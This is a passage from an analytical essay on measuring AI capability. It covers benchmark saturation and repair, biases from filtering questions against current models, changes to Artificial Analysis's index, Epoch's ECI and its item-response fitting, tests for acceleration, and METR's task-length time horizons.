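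Some of this improvement came from repairs to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro's earlier score of 38% was 18 correct answers out of 48 scored problems. If those 48 included all 19 faulty problems and the model got no credit for any of them, it solved 18 of the 29 sound ones, or 62%. A model no better than GPT-5.4 Pro might therefore have scored about that on the revised test, in which case the rise to 97.6% would be about 36 percentage points rather than 60.

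### Choosing questions that current models fail

Designers often make a new benchmark hard by testing candidate questions on current models. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, rejected submissions that leading models could already answer. This filtering also makes those models look worse than they are.

Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate questions. A model has a 50% chance of solving each of 600 of them and no chance of solving the other 400, so its expected score is 30%. The designer gives the model one try at each question and keeps the ones it fails. That leaves about 300 of the 600 and all of the 400, or about 700 questions in total. The model's score on this set is 0%, because the set contains only questions it failed. If the same model takes the test again, it will solve about half of the 300, or 150 questions, and score about 21%. The score rises even though the model hasn't improved,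 because its first failures were partly bad luck.

Testing the model more times on each question reduces this effect. If the designer keeps only questions that the model fails four times in a row, about 38 of the 600 remain, and the model scores about 4% when retested on them.

Filtering can also distort rankings. Suppose a second model is equally good, but which questions it can solve is independent of which ones the first can. It would score 30% on the 700 remaining questions and appear well ahead of the first model. A fairer method would filter with models that won't appear in the comparison, or with several models from different companies.

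Questions with wrong answer keys also survive this kind of filter, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 candidates have wrong answer keys that no model would match, their share rises from 5% to about 7% after the filtering described above. If a much better model solves 90% of the 950 sound questions, the filter leaves 95 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so about a third of the new benchmark is wrong. Designers who filter with better models need to check the surviving questions more carefully. This may be one reason audits find so many errors in very hard benchmarks.

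### Why each replacement costs more

Esposito and Zhang explain the rising cost with a simple model. They write the usefulness of an item for separating the best models as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is the item's exposure to contamination or training to the test, from 0 to 1. The function φ is largest when θ equals c. An item that is far too easy or far too hard separates nobody, and a fully exposed item is useless at any difficulty. As c rises, designers have to keep writing harder items, which only a shrinking group of experts can do. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. This is plausible, and they support it with data on what such experts earn, but it is an assumption of the model and not a result.

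They also argue that private companies will spend too little on good benchmarks, because a trustworthy score benefits everyone and the company that pays for it gets only part of the value. An AI developer could fund a benchmark, but it may then see the questions. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions.

Human baselines can cost more than writing the questions. GPQA cost roughly $100,000. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks, at 32 hours per task, takes 3,200 hours of work, which would cost $480,000 at the $150 an hour that METR paid programmers in its 2025 trial. The total could easily pass $1 million if the tasks need rarer specialists or if some people give up and have to be replaced.

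ARC Prize has kept its human baselines cheaper by using puzzles that need no special training, but it now tests many more people. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people tried the first version's private puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people. Participants received $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed. If each person attended one session, the session fees alone came to about $53,000.

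A new benchmark also takes time to build, and models improve in the meantime. ARC Prize published lessons from a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in August 2025, seven months before the full launch, so it spent longer preparing the benchmark than Astra took to saturate it. ARC Prize had planned to release a new version every year up to the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). If each version lasts only five months, there will be no unsaturated version for more than half of each year.

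It is also hard to predict which weaknesses will last. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve, but with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

AI can reduce some of these costs. Epoch AI used it to review FrontierMath and flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Experts still had to check the flagged problems, but AI could help them find the ones most likely to be wrong.

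### Refreshed questions, hidden questions and open-ended scores

A cheaper option is to keep a benchmark's format and regularly replace its items. This works well where new tasks keep appearing, as they do with software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's refreshed version of ExploitBench uses 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the original but 5.5% on the new version, or 11.5% with looser limits. Astra also did much worse on the new version, which again left much room for improvement. Models could not have learned about the flaws before they became public.

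The main difficulty with refreshing test items is keeping the new ones as hard as the old ones. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, so the highest possible score is unknown. Because the test uses only 20 flaws, a few easy ones in the next edition could raise scores by 10 points or more even if the models stayed the same.

Hiding some of a benchmark's questions helps show whether access to the others has inflated scores, because a model that benefited should do better on the accessible ones. OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 scored problems in FrontierMath's original Tier 4, and Epoch kept the other 20 hidden. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the accessible problems and 55% of the hidden ones, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On Tiers 1 to 3 it did better on the accessible problems, 52% against 42%. Epoch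 considered neither difference statistically significant. These results are some evidence against a large unfair advantage, but the standard error of the Tier 4 difference is about 14 points, so the check could easily miss a moderate one.

Hidden tests can still saturate, but open-ended scores have no fixed maximum. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Artificial Analysis mostly compares models' work in pairs and calculates Elo ratings, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. A better model can always get a higher rating, as long as the AI judges can recognise better work. A judge comparing two reports that are both better than anything it could write may choose the one with nicer formatting.

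Such ratings still need a reference point, and changing it makes old and new ratings hard to compare. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis fixed human experts at 1000 on its version of GDPval, and Claude Fable 5 led with 1818. In September it switched to fixing a DeepSeek model at 1600. Ratings can also have a ceiling again when they become part of an index. Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase ratings to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (Elo − 500)/2000, so improvement beyond 2500 would not raise that number unless the firm changed the formula.

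### Unsolved problems

Benchmarks can also avoid leaked answers by using problems that nobody has solved. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model trained before then could not have memorised a proof, although it might have learned techniques that lead to one.

Without an answer key, the benchmark needs another way to check solutions. Some earlier benchmarks, including FrontierMath: Open Problems, ask for an object that a computer can test, such as a graph with certain properties. But most open problems call for a general proof instead. And if the object doesn't exist, the task is impossible. FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10% to 40% of its problems are unsolvable. Adamczewski and Bloom instead write each conjecture in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and the model has to prove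 or disprove it. A program then checks every step of the proof. A false conjecture is still a fair task because the model can disprove it.

One of the two problems Astra solved within the $300 budget was a question by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi about infinite networks. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, including one that Erdős had posed by 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra showed that it need not be. Astra's cheapest solution to this problem cost $405, so it doesn't count toward the official score.

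The benchmark can't yet distinguish between most models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.8% and 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, but both scored zero on this one. They may have found arguments that they couldn't write in Lean, especially where Lean's library lacks standard results that the proof needs.

Each problem also becomes a less reliable test once someone publishes a solution, because later models may learn it. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore suggest removing solved problems and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the new scores can't be compared with those already published. Suppose the next model could solve the two problems Astra solved and one more. It would score 4.4% (3 out of 68) on the original set but only 1.5% (1 out of 66) on the remaining problems, which is lower than Astra's published 3% even though it solved more problems.

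First Proof, another project, uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. This ensures that every problem has a solution, but grading takes a lot of work. In the second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems. The systems produced at least one passing solution for seven of the ten problems, so this type of test may also saturate soon.

The high scores on mathematics benchmarks came with real achievements. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, which he had found with Claude Fable 5. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Bloom had criticised the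 use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, partly because many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he and Adamczewski call the solutions to the unit distance conjecture and two other well-known Erdős problems a watershed moment.

These successes are strong evidence that rising scores on FrontierMath reflected more than memorised answers or practice with one type of question. They don't show how often AI succeeds, because companies rarely announce how many problems their models failed to solve or how much help people gave. Adamczewski and Bloom's 3% is less impressive than a list of famous solutions, but it accounts for failures and involves no human guidance. It measures only whether a model can solve a given problem, not whether it can choose a good one, which is often the harder part of research.

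### How new versions break a time series

Artificial Analysis often updates its index, and harder tests can lower a model's score even when its ability hasn't changed. GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0, according to AIgazine's *AI model index shows Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 leading*. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that the same model led version 4.0 in January 2026 with a score of 51. The score fell 22 points because Artificial Analysis had replaced three fairly easy tests with harder ones.

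A smaller change happened in August, when scores rose slightly because the firm had improved its grading. Then in September it released two new versions within about a week. It had deliberately held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but Artificial Analysis (2026) decided that models were improving too quickly to wait. The same five models had these scores before and after:

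| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.7 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62.1 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9 | 47 | −14 |

On the old version, OpenAI's Astra ranked fourth of the five models and scored only 0.3 points higher than its predecessor, Sol. On the new version, Astra tied for first and led Sol by 6 points, so the two versions give very different estimates of how much OpenAI's models had improved.

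The new version may well be the better guide. Artificial Analysis chose tests that are harder, closer to real work and less saturated, and it raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 45%. But the new tests measure a different mix of abilities. For instance, the firm replaced a test of banking customer service with one of business workflows across many applications, where Astra does especially well.

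No single correction can join the two series. Adding 12 points to every new score would roughly restore the old scores of the three Claude models, but it would put Astra about 4 points too high and Sol about 2 points too low. Statistical methods can link tests through models tested on both, but these also rely on the assumption that the tests measure much the same thing. As a simpler precaution, Raschka records the index version and date with each set of scores in *AA Intelligence Index*.

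By October, Artificial Analysis had removed, replaced or revised every test in the June version of its index. To see how much models had improved since June, it would have to run the older models on the new tests or the newer models on the old ones. It still runs newer models on IFBench, which tests how well models follow instructions, although it dropped IFBench from the index because the scores no longer distinguished the best models.

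## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Scores from different versions of Artificial Analysis's index are hard to compare because the firm keeps changing the tests. A statistical index can reduce this problem by estimating how difficult each benchmark is and adjusting for it. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) does this to combine results from many benchmarks into one score for each model, which people use to compare models released years apart.

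### How overlapping results connect old and new benchmarks

Suppose a company releases three models, a year apart. The oldest scores 50% on an easy benchmark, and the second scores 88%. Researchers then switch to a hard benchmark, on which the second model scores 12% and the newest scores 50%. Nobody has given the oldest and newest models the same test, but we can compare each with the second model.

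Item response theory turns such comparisons into numbers. It is a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test takers' ability and items' difficulty together from the pattern of results. Epoch's version, as Lewis presents it, treats each whole benchmark as one item:

score = σ(a(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- a is the benchmark's discrimination, which is how steeply scores rise as models become more capable.
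- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%.

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In the example, suppose a is 1 for both benchmarks and the easy benchmark's difficulty is 0. The oldest model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. The second model scores 88% on it, so its capability is about 2, because σ(2) is 88%. The second model scores 12% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above the model's capability, or about 4. The newest model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also about 4. The second model's capability estimate is the same on both benchmarks, although its scores are 88% and 12%.

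The result changes if the hard benchmark has a higher discrimination. With a = 2, a model that scores 12% is only 1 unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and the newest model's capability is 3 instead of 4. We can't tell from the four scores which answer is right, because there are five unknown values even after we choose a zero and a unit for the scale. Epoch therefore needs scores from many models tested on several of the same benchmarks.

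Epoch's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that together best predict the actual benchmark scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. These scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because this choice is arbitrary, it makes no sense to call a model that scores 165 "10% more capable" than GPT-5, which an early version of the scale put at 2.7.

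Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the index, and a typical model has scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. By comparison, a test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. If every model had a score on every benchmark, adding up the scores would rank the models in almost the same order as the index does. The missing scores are the main reason to use the more complicated method, and they also make its results less certain.

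### How the curve sets the distances

Suppose two models score 88% and 27% on a benchmark with a = 1. The logistic curve puts the first about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and the second about 1 unit below, so they are about 3 units apart. Each unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so the first model's odds are about 20 times the second's.

Epoch uses the logistic curve because it is the usual choice, and a different curve would give different distances:

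| Curve | From 50% to 88% | From 88% to 99% | Second step compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.99 | 2.60 | 1.3 times as large |
| Normal (from the bell curve) | 1.17 | 1.15 | about equal |
| Straight line | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.3 times as large |

Each row uses different units, so only the last column can be compared across rows. If a model went from 50% to 88% in one year and to 99% in the next, its progress would have sped up on the logistic curve, stayed steady on the normal curve and slowed sharply on the straight line.

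A logistic curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the data almost equally well. Lewis cites a comparison from Epoch's own paper on the index, in which the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line explained 86.8%. Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad picture, partly because ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' simple rank order. Most models have also been tested on some benchmark where they score near the middle, where the curves are similar. The choice probably matters more for the newest models, which are close to the maximum on many benchmarks.

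Errors also affect the index more when scores are near the maximum. If cheating or leaked answers add 5 points to a score of 50%, the model moves up by 0.2 units on the logistic curve, but adding 5 points to a score of 88% moves it up by 0.6. Results on other benchmarks reduce the effect of the error, unless the developer has inflated those too.

Epoch also has to allow for guessing and for faulty answer keys. For one of its other indexes, it adjusts raw scores with the formula

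adjusted score = (raw score − guessing rate)/(highest possible score − guessing rate)

and treats negative results as zero. On a four-option test where faulty questions limit the highest possible score to 94%, a raw score of 90% becomes 94.2%, which is 2.8 units above the difficulty if a is 1. If the true limit is 92%, the same raw score becomes 97.0%, or 3.5 units. A small mistake about the ceiling can therefore move a leading model by more than half a unit on that test.

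In November 2026 Epoch began fitting the index with a Bayesian method, which calculates how probable different values are instead of looking only for the best fit. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) explains that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by only about 1 point on average. They give a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

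The probability can be this high even though Fable 5.1 was only a few points behind, because the gap between two models can be more certain than either score. Leading models' scores tend to have 90% intervals about 6 points wide, but if Epoch has misjudged the difficulty of a benchmark that both models were tested on, the error moves both scores in the same direction.

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a weakness in the new method that will grow as more benchmarks saturate. The logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so an analyst may have to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. On a benchmark with a = 1, replacing 100% with 99% would put the model 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, while using 99.9% would put it 6.9 units above.

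### Epoch's test for acceleration

According to Epoch AI, the record ECI score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and by 14 points a year among reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. By December its o1 model had reached 142.7, while GPT-4.5, an ordinary model released two months later, scored 137.6.

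Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for the same change in four measures:

- the ECI
- the length of task that models complete half the time in METR's tests, on a logarithmic scale
- an index of mathematics benchmarks, fitted question by question
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write code to classify data

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, a line that could bend once, and five curves that steepen in different ways. One of the five rises to infinity at a finite date.

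A flexible curve can fit past scores very well and still be useless for predicting new ones. Epoch therefore fitted each curve only to the scores of models released before a certain date and measured how well the curve predicted the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up. For those three, the pair of lines made the best predictions overall, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by progress about two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. A steady faster rate and a rate that keeps rising lead to very different forecasts after a few years. The pair of lines also benefited from the researchers knowing when reasoning models had appeared,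 which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known.

The conclusions held up when Epoch prepared the data in four different ways. In one, it filled in daily values between record-setting models so that more frequent releases alone would not look like faster progress.

WeirdML V2 showed no speed-up, and a single straight line predicted its results best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data cover only about one year before reasoning models appeared, so the test for a speed-up could easily miss one.

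The other three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming tasks, which developers have deliberately targeted and a computer can check. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other areas. It also can't tell which change caused the speedup, because developers started using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

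METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is based on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. The estimate compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The earlier period already includes the arrival of reasoning models, so this would be an acceleration on top of the one Epoch found.

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on clearly specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

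The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Epoch's public scores allow a rough check. This table uses the best available model near the start and end of each period:

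| | Early 2024 | Autumn 2025 | November 2026 | Points a year, before and after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic only | 126.5 | 146.9 | 174 | 12.9, then 24.4 | 1.9 |
| All developers | 126.5 | 150.3 | 174 | 14.8, then 21.8 | 1.5 |

Anthropic had the best model at the start and at the end, so the two rows differ only in the middle. In autumn 2025, its best model was 3.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. Some of Anthropic's acceleration therefore looks like one company catching up and then moving ahead, which is weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress as a whole. The ratios are also sensitive to small errors. If Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 were 3 points too high, the ratios would fall to about 1.7 and 1.3. That score also comes from Epoch's new fitting method, while the other scores are older.

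A calculation from three points can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. If Anthropic had kept to its earlier rate and gained an extra 13 points from one breakthrough, the ratio would be the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the company's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump, at a model called Mythos, but that the internal models METR was able to include rule this out. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

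Outsiders can't check most of the other evidence because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

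Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws a much larger conclusion from the estimate, arguing that human researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. Faster researchers can speed up only part of the process, because better models and the experiments that produce new ideas also depend partly on computing power. In Cotra's simple model, doubling overall progress requires software improvements to arrive about two to three times as fast, and researchers' output must increase by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra suggests that the current figure may be about ten.

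The squaring makes this argument very sensitive to the starting number. If software improvements were arriving 1.5 times as fast, researchers would need to be only about 2.3 times as productive under the same model. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, calls the result very uncertain. The argument also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress in 2026 as it did in 2024.

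### Lewis's objection

Lewis doubts that assumption but accepts that a single score can rank models reasonably well. The objection is about the distances between scores, which any claim about acceleration depends on.

Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models and those they expect soon, so a benchmark's properties depend on the models it measures. If real progress is constant but each new benchmark has a higher discrimination (a) than the last, an index calculated with a fixed at 1 will show progress speeding up. For example, on a benchmark with a = 1.5, a model that improves by 1 unit can go from 50% to 82%, which the index would wrongly record as an improvement of 1.5 units.

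The ECI estimates each benchmark's discrimination separately, so in principle it corrects for this. But the correction works only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted or stretched. Lewis doubts this holds for AI benchmarks. If the curves can have any rising shape, the data still show which model is more capable, but not by how much.

Human testing has a similar problem. When researchers put exams for different school years on one scale, some methods show children's progress speeding up with age and others show it slowing down, and it is hard to tell which is right.

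The mix of abilities in the index may have changed too. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began releasing reasoning models. Suppose models improve at a constant 1 unit a year in general knowledge and 3 units a year in reasoning. An index that gives knowledge 80% of the weight and reasoning 20% rises by 1.4 units a year. If new benchmarks reverse those weights, the index rises by 2.6 units a year, so progress appears to accelerate even though models are improving no faster in either ability.

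Lewis reran Epoch's software to look for signs of this. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards had about 1.5 times the average discrimination of older ones, or about twice when the penalty on extreme values was removed. The pattern across Epoch's four measures also loosely fits. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with fairly low discrimination. Most of the maths index comes from newer benchmarks, which have higher discrimination than its one old benchmark. Lewis makes a related argument about METR's task lengths, and so does not count their agreement with the ECI as independent confirmation.

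Lewis acknowledges that this evidence is far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the ECI could be adjusting for this correctly. Older benchmarks may also seem to have low discrimination only because most models in the data are recent and score near the maximum on them.

Epoch found an acceleration in three measures built in different ways, and it remained under several ways of preparing the data. Epoch also tested the curves on models they had not been fitted to, which makes it less likely that the faster trend is an accident of curve fitting. But a curve can predict future scores well on a distorted scale if the distortion continues, so this test doesn't answer Lewis's objection. All three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on the same kinds of tasks.

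Refitting the index separately on benchmarks from before 2024 and on later ones could test whether a change in the benchmarks explains the upward bend in late 2024. If the trend bends then in both versions, that explanation is a poor one. If both trends are straight and the bend appears only when the benchmarks are combined, Lewis is probably right. Lewis did not run this test because splitting such sparse data could hide a real acceleration. Researchers would first need to run the same models, from GPT-4 to the newest ones, on many more benchmarks from both periods. The oldest benchmarks might still be of little use, because today's models score close to the maximum on them.

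A more informative test would be a single mathematics benchmark with problems ranging from school exercises to research questions, all given to every model released since 2023. WeirdML can't distinguish between the two explanations because it is a single benchmark and, according to Epoch, recent training has also neglected it. A broad mathematics benchmark would still be a single test, but developers have trained heavily on mathematics. If progress on it sped up in late 2024, that would support the training explanation, while steady progress would support Lewis's.

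Even a clear acceleration on that benchmark would show only that models were improving faster at solving maths problems. Lewis argues that nobody knows how to convert such a measure into general capability, and the same applies to more precise measures, such as how accurately a model predicts text. I think that progress on maths and coding benchmarks probably did speed up in 2024, but that "two to three times as fast" describes the change in the index more accurately than the change in AI progress overall.

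### What a single number hides

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, it took first place on the index with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch also calculates separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A software company that chose between the two by overall score would have picked the weaker model for software engineering.

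Epoch's later estimate of a 99% probability that Astra was "more capable" than Fable 5.1 does not contradict this. That probability refers to the general capability that the ECI estimates, which depends on the mix of benchmarks, not to whether Astra will do better on a particular customer's task. In Epoch's October tests on its own work, the two models had the same average score.

Comparing Astra's two specialised scores is harder than comparing two models within one subject. If both indexes give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, as Epoch's April maths index did, Astra's 170 in mathematics puts it as far ahead of GPT-5 as GPT-5 is ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its lead over GPT-5 in software, where it scores 164, is 70% of the gap between the two older models. But that gap of 20 points may represent different amounts of progress in each subject, so we can't conclude from these scores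 that Astra is better at mathematics than at programming.

The overall scores also change after publication. By October, Mantell and Stewart put Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164, and in November Bogaart and colleagues put Astra at 169 instead of 166. A model's score can change even when the model doesn't, because new results alter Epoch's estimates of both the model's capability and the benchmarks' difficulty.

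Measuring the gap between models in time avoids some of these problems. In October Epoch found that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) scored about the same on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That lag would stay the same if Epoch chose a different curve that kept the models in the same order.

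## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's best-known measure of progress is a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task it is expected to complete about half the time. Length means how long the task takes a skilled person, so the measure is in hours and minutes instead of index points.

METR's graph of time horizons against release dates has had a lot of influence outside the field. The New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write that the graph also encouraged calls to slow AI development, including from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

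### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes 3 seconds. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes about 8 hours, and the longest tasks take around 30 hours.

METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For two people who took 1 hour and 4 hours, that gives 2 hours. When METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's estimate. AI agents then attempt each task several times.

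Models nearly always succeed at the shortest tasks and often fail at the longest. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results. The formula, which METR (2026) explains in a note on its modelling assumptions, amounts to

log-odds of success = b × log₂(h/t)

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50% time horizon.
- b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task's length doubles.

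The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. When t equals h, the log-odds are 0, so the model has a 50% chance of success.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes, or almost 12 hours. Suppose b is 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. The task therefore has to be 1.39/0.6 = 2.31 halvings shorter than 719 minutes, which makes it about 145 minutes long. The same calculation gives the horizon for any success rate:

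| Chance of success | Length of task if b is 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 719 minutes |
| 80% | 145 minutes |
| 90% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | Less than 4 minutes |

The 0.6 is only an illustration. METR's actual curve for Opus 4.6 was flatter, with an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

The 80% horizon is also less reliable than the 50% one. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limitations that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. If a model starts solving a few very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at short tasks.

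### What a 12-hour horizon means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, using human time as the unit. Many people misread it as how long a model can work by itself. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, so Opus 4.6 might well finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon.

A model also tends to succeed every time on some tasks near its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with about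 60% if the attempts had been independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests, but a user who learns which tasks a model can do may be able to rely on it for those.

A task has to be a single piece of work. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could divide them up. A better example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

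METR times people who are new to the task, so it compares a 2-hour task to 2 hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. The tasks are also much cleaner than most real work. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI with a 12-hour horizon on its software tasks could have a horizon of only minutes on another kind of work.

### The tests run out of hard tasks

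A time horizon has no maximum, but researchers need long tasks to measure long horizons. By early 2026, METR did not have enough long tasks that the best models still failed.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
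| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, so the figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little too high compared with the last row.

Opus 4.6 succeeded at more than 80% of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks that would take people longer than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. With so few longer tasks, METR could hardly distinguish a horizon of 12 hours from one of 60.

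This happened even though METR had just enlarged the test. Version 1.1, from January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest.

The new tasks also changed the trend. The estimated horizons of the two GPT-4 versions that METR re-estimated fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 (about 4.3 months). METR thinks this is mainly because the new tasks have a somewhat different mix of difficulty, though the two estimates also use slightly different sets of models. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled about every 196 days on either version of the task suite.

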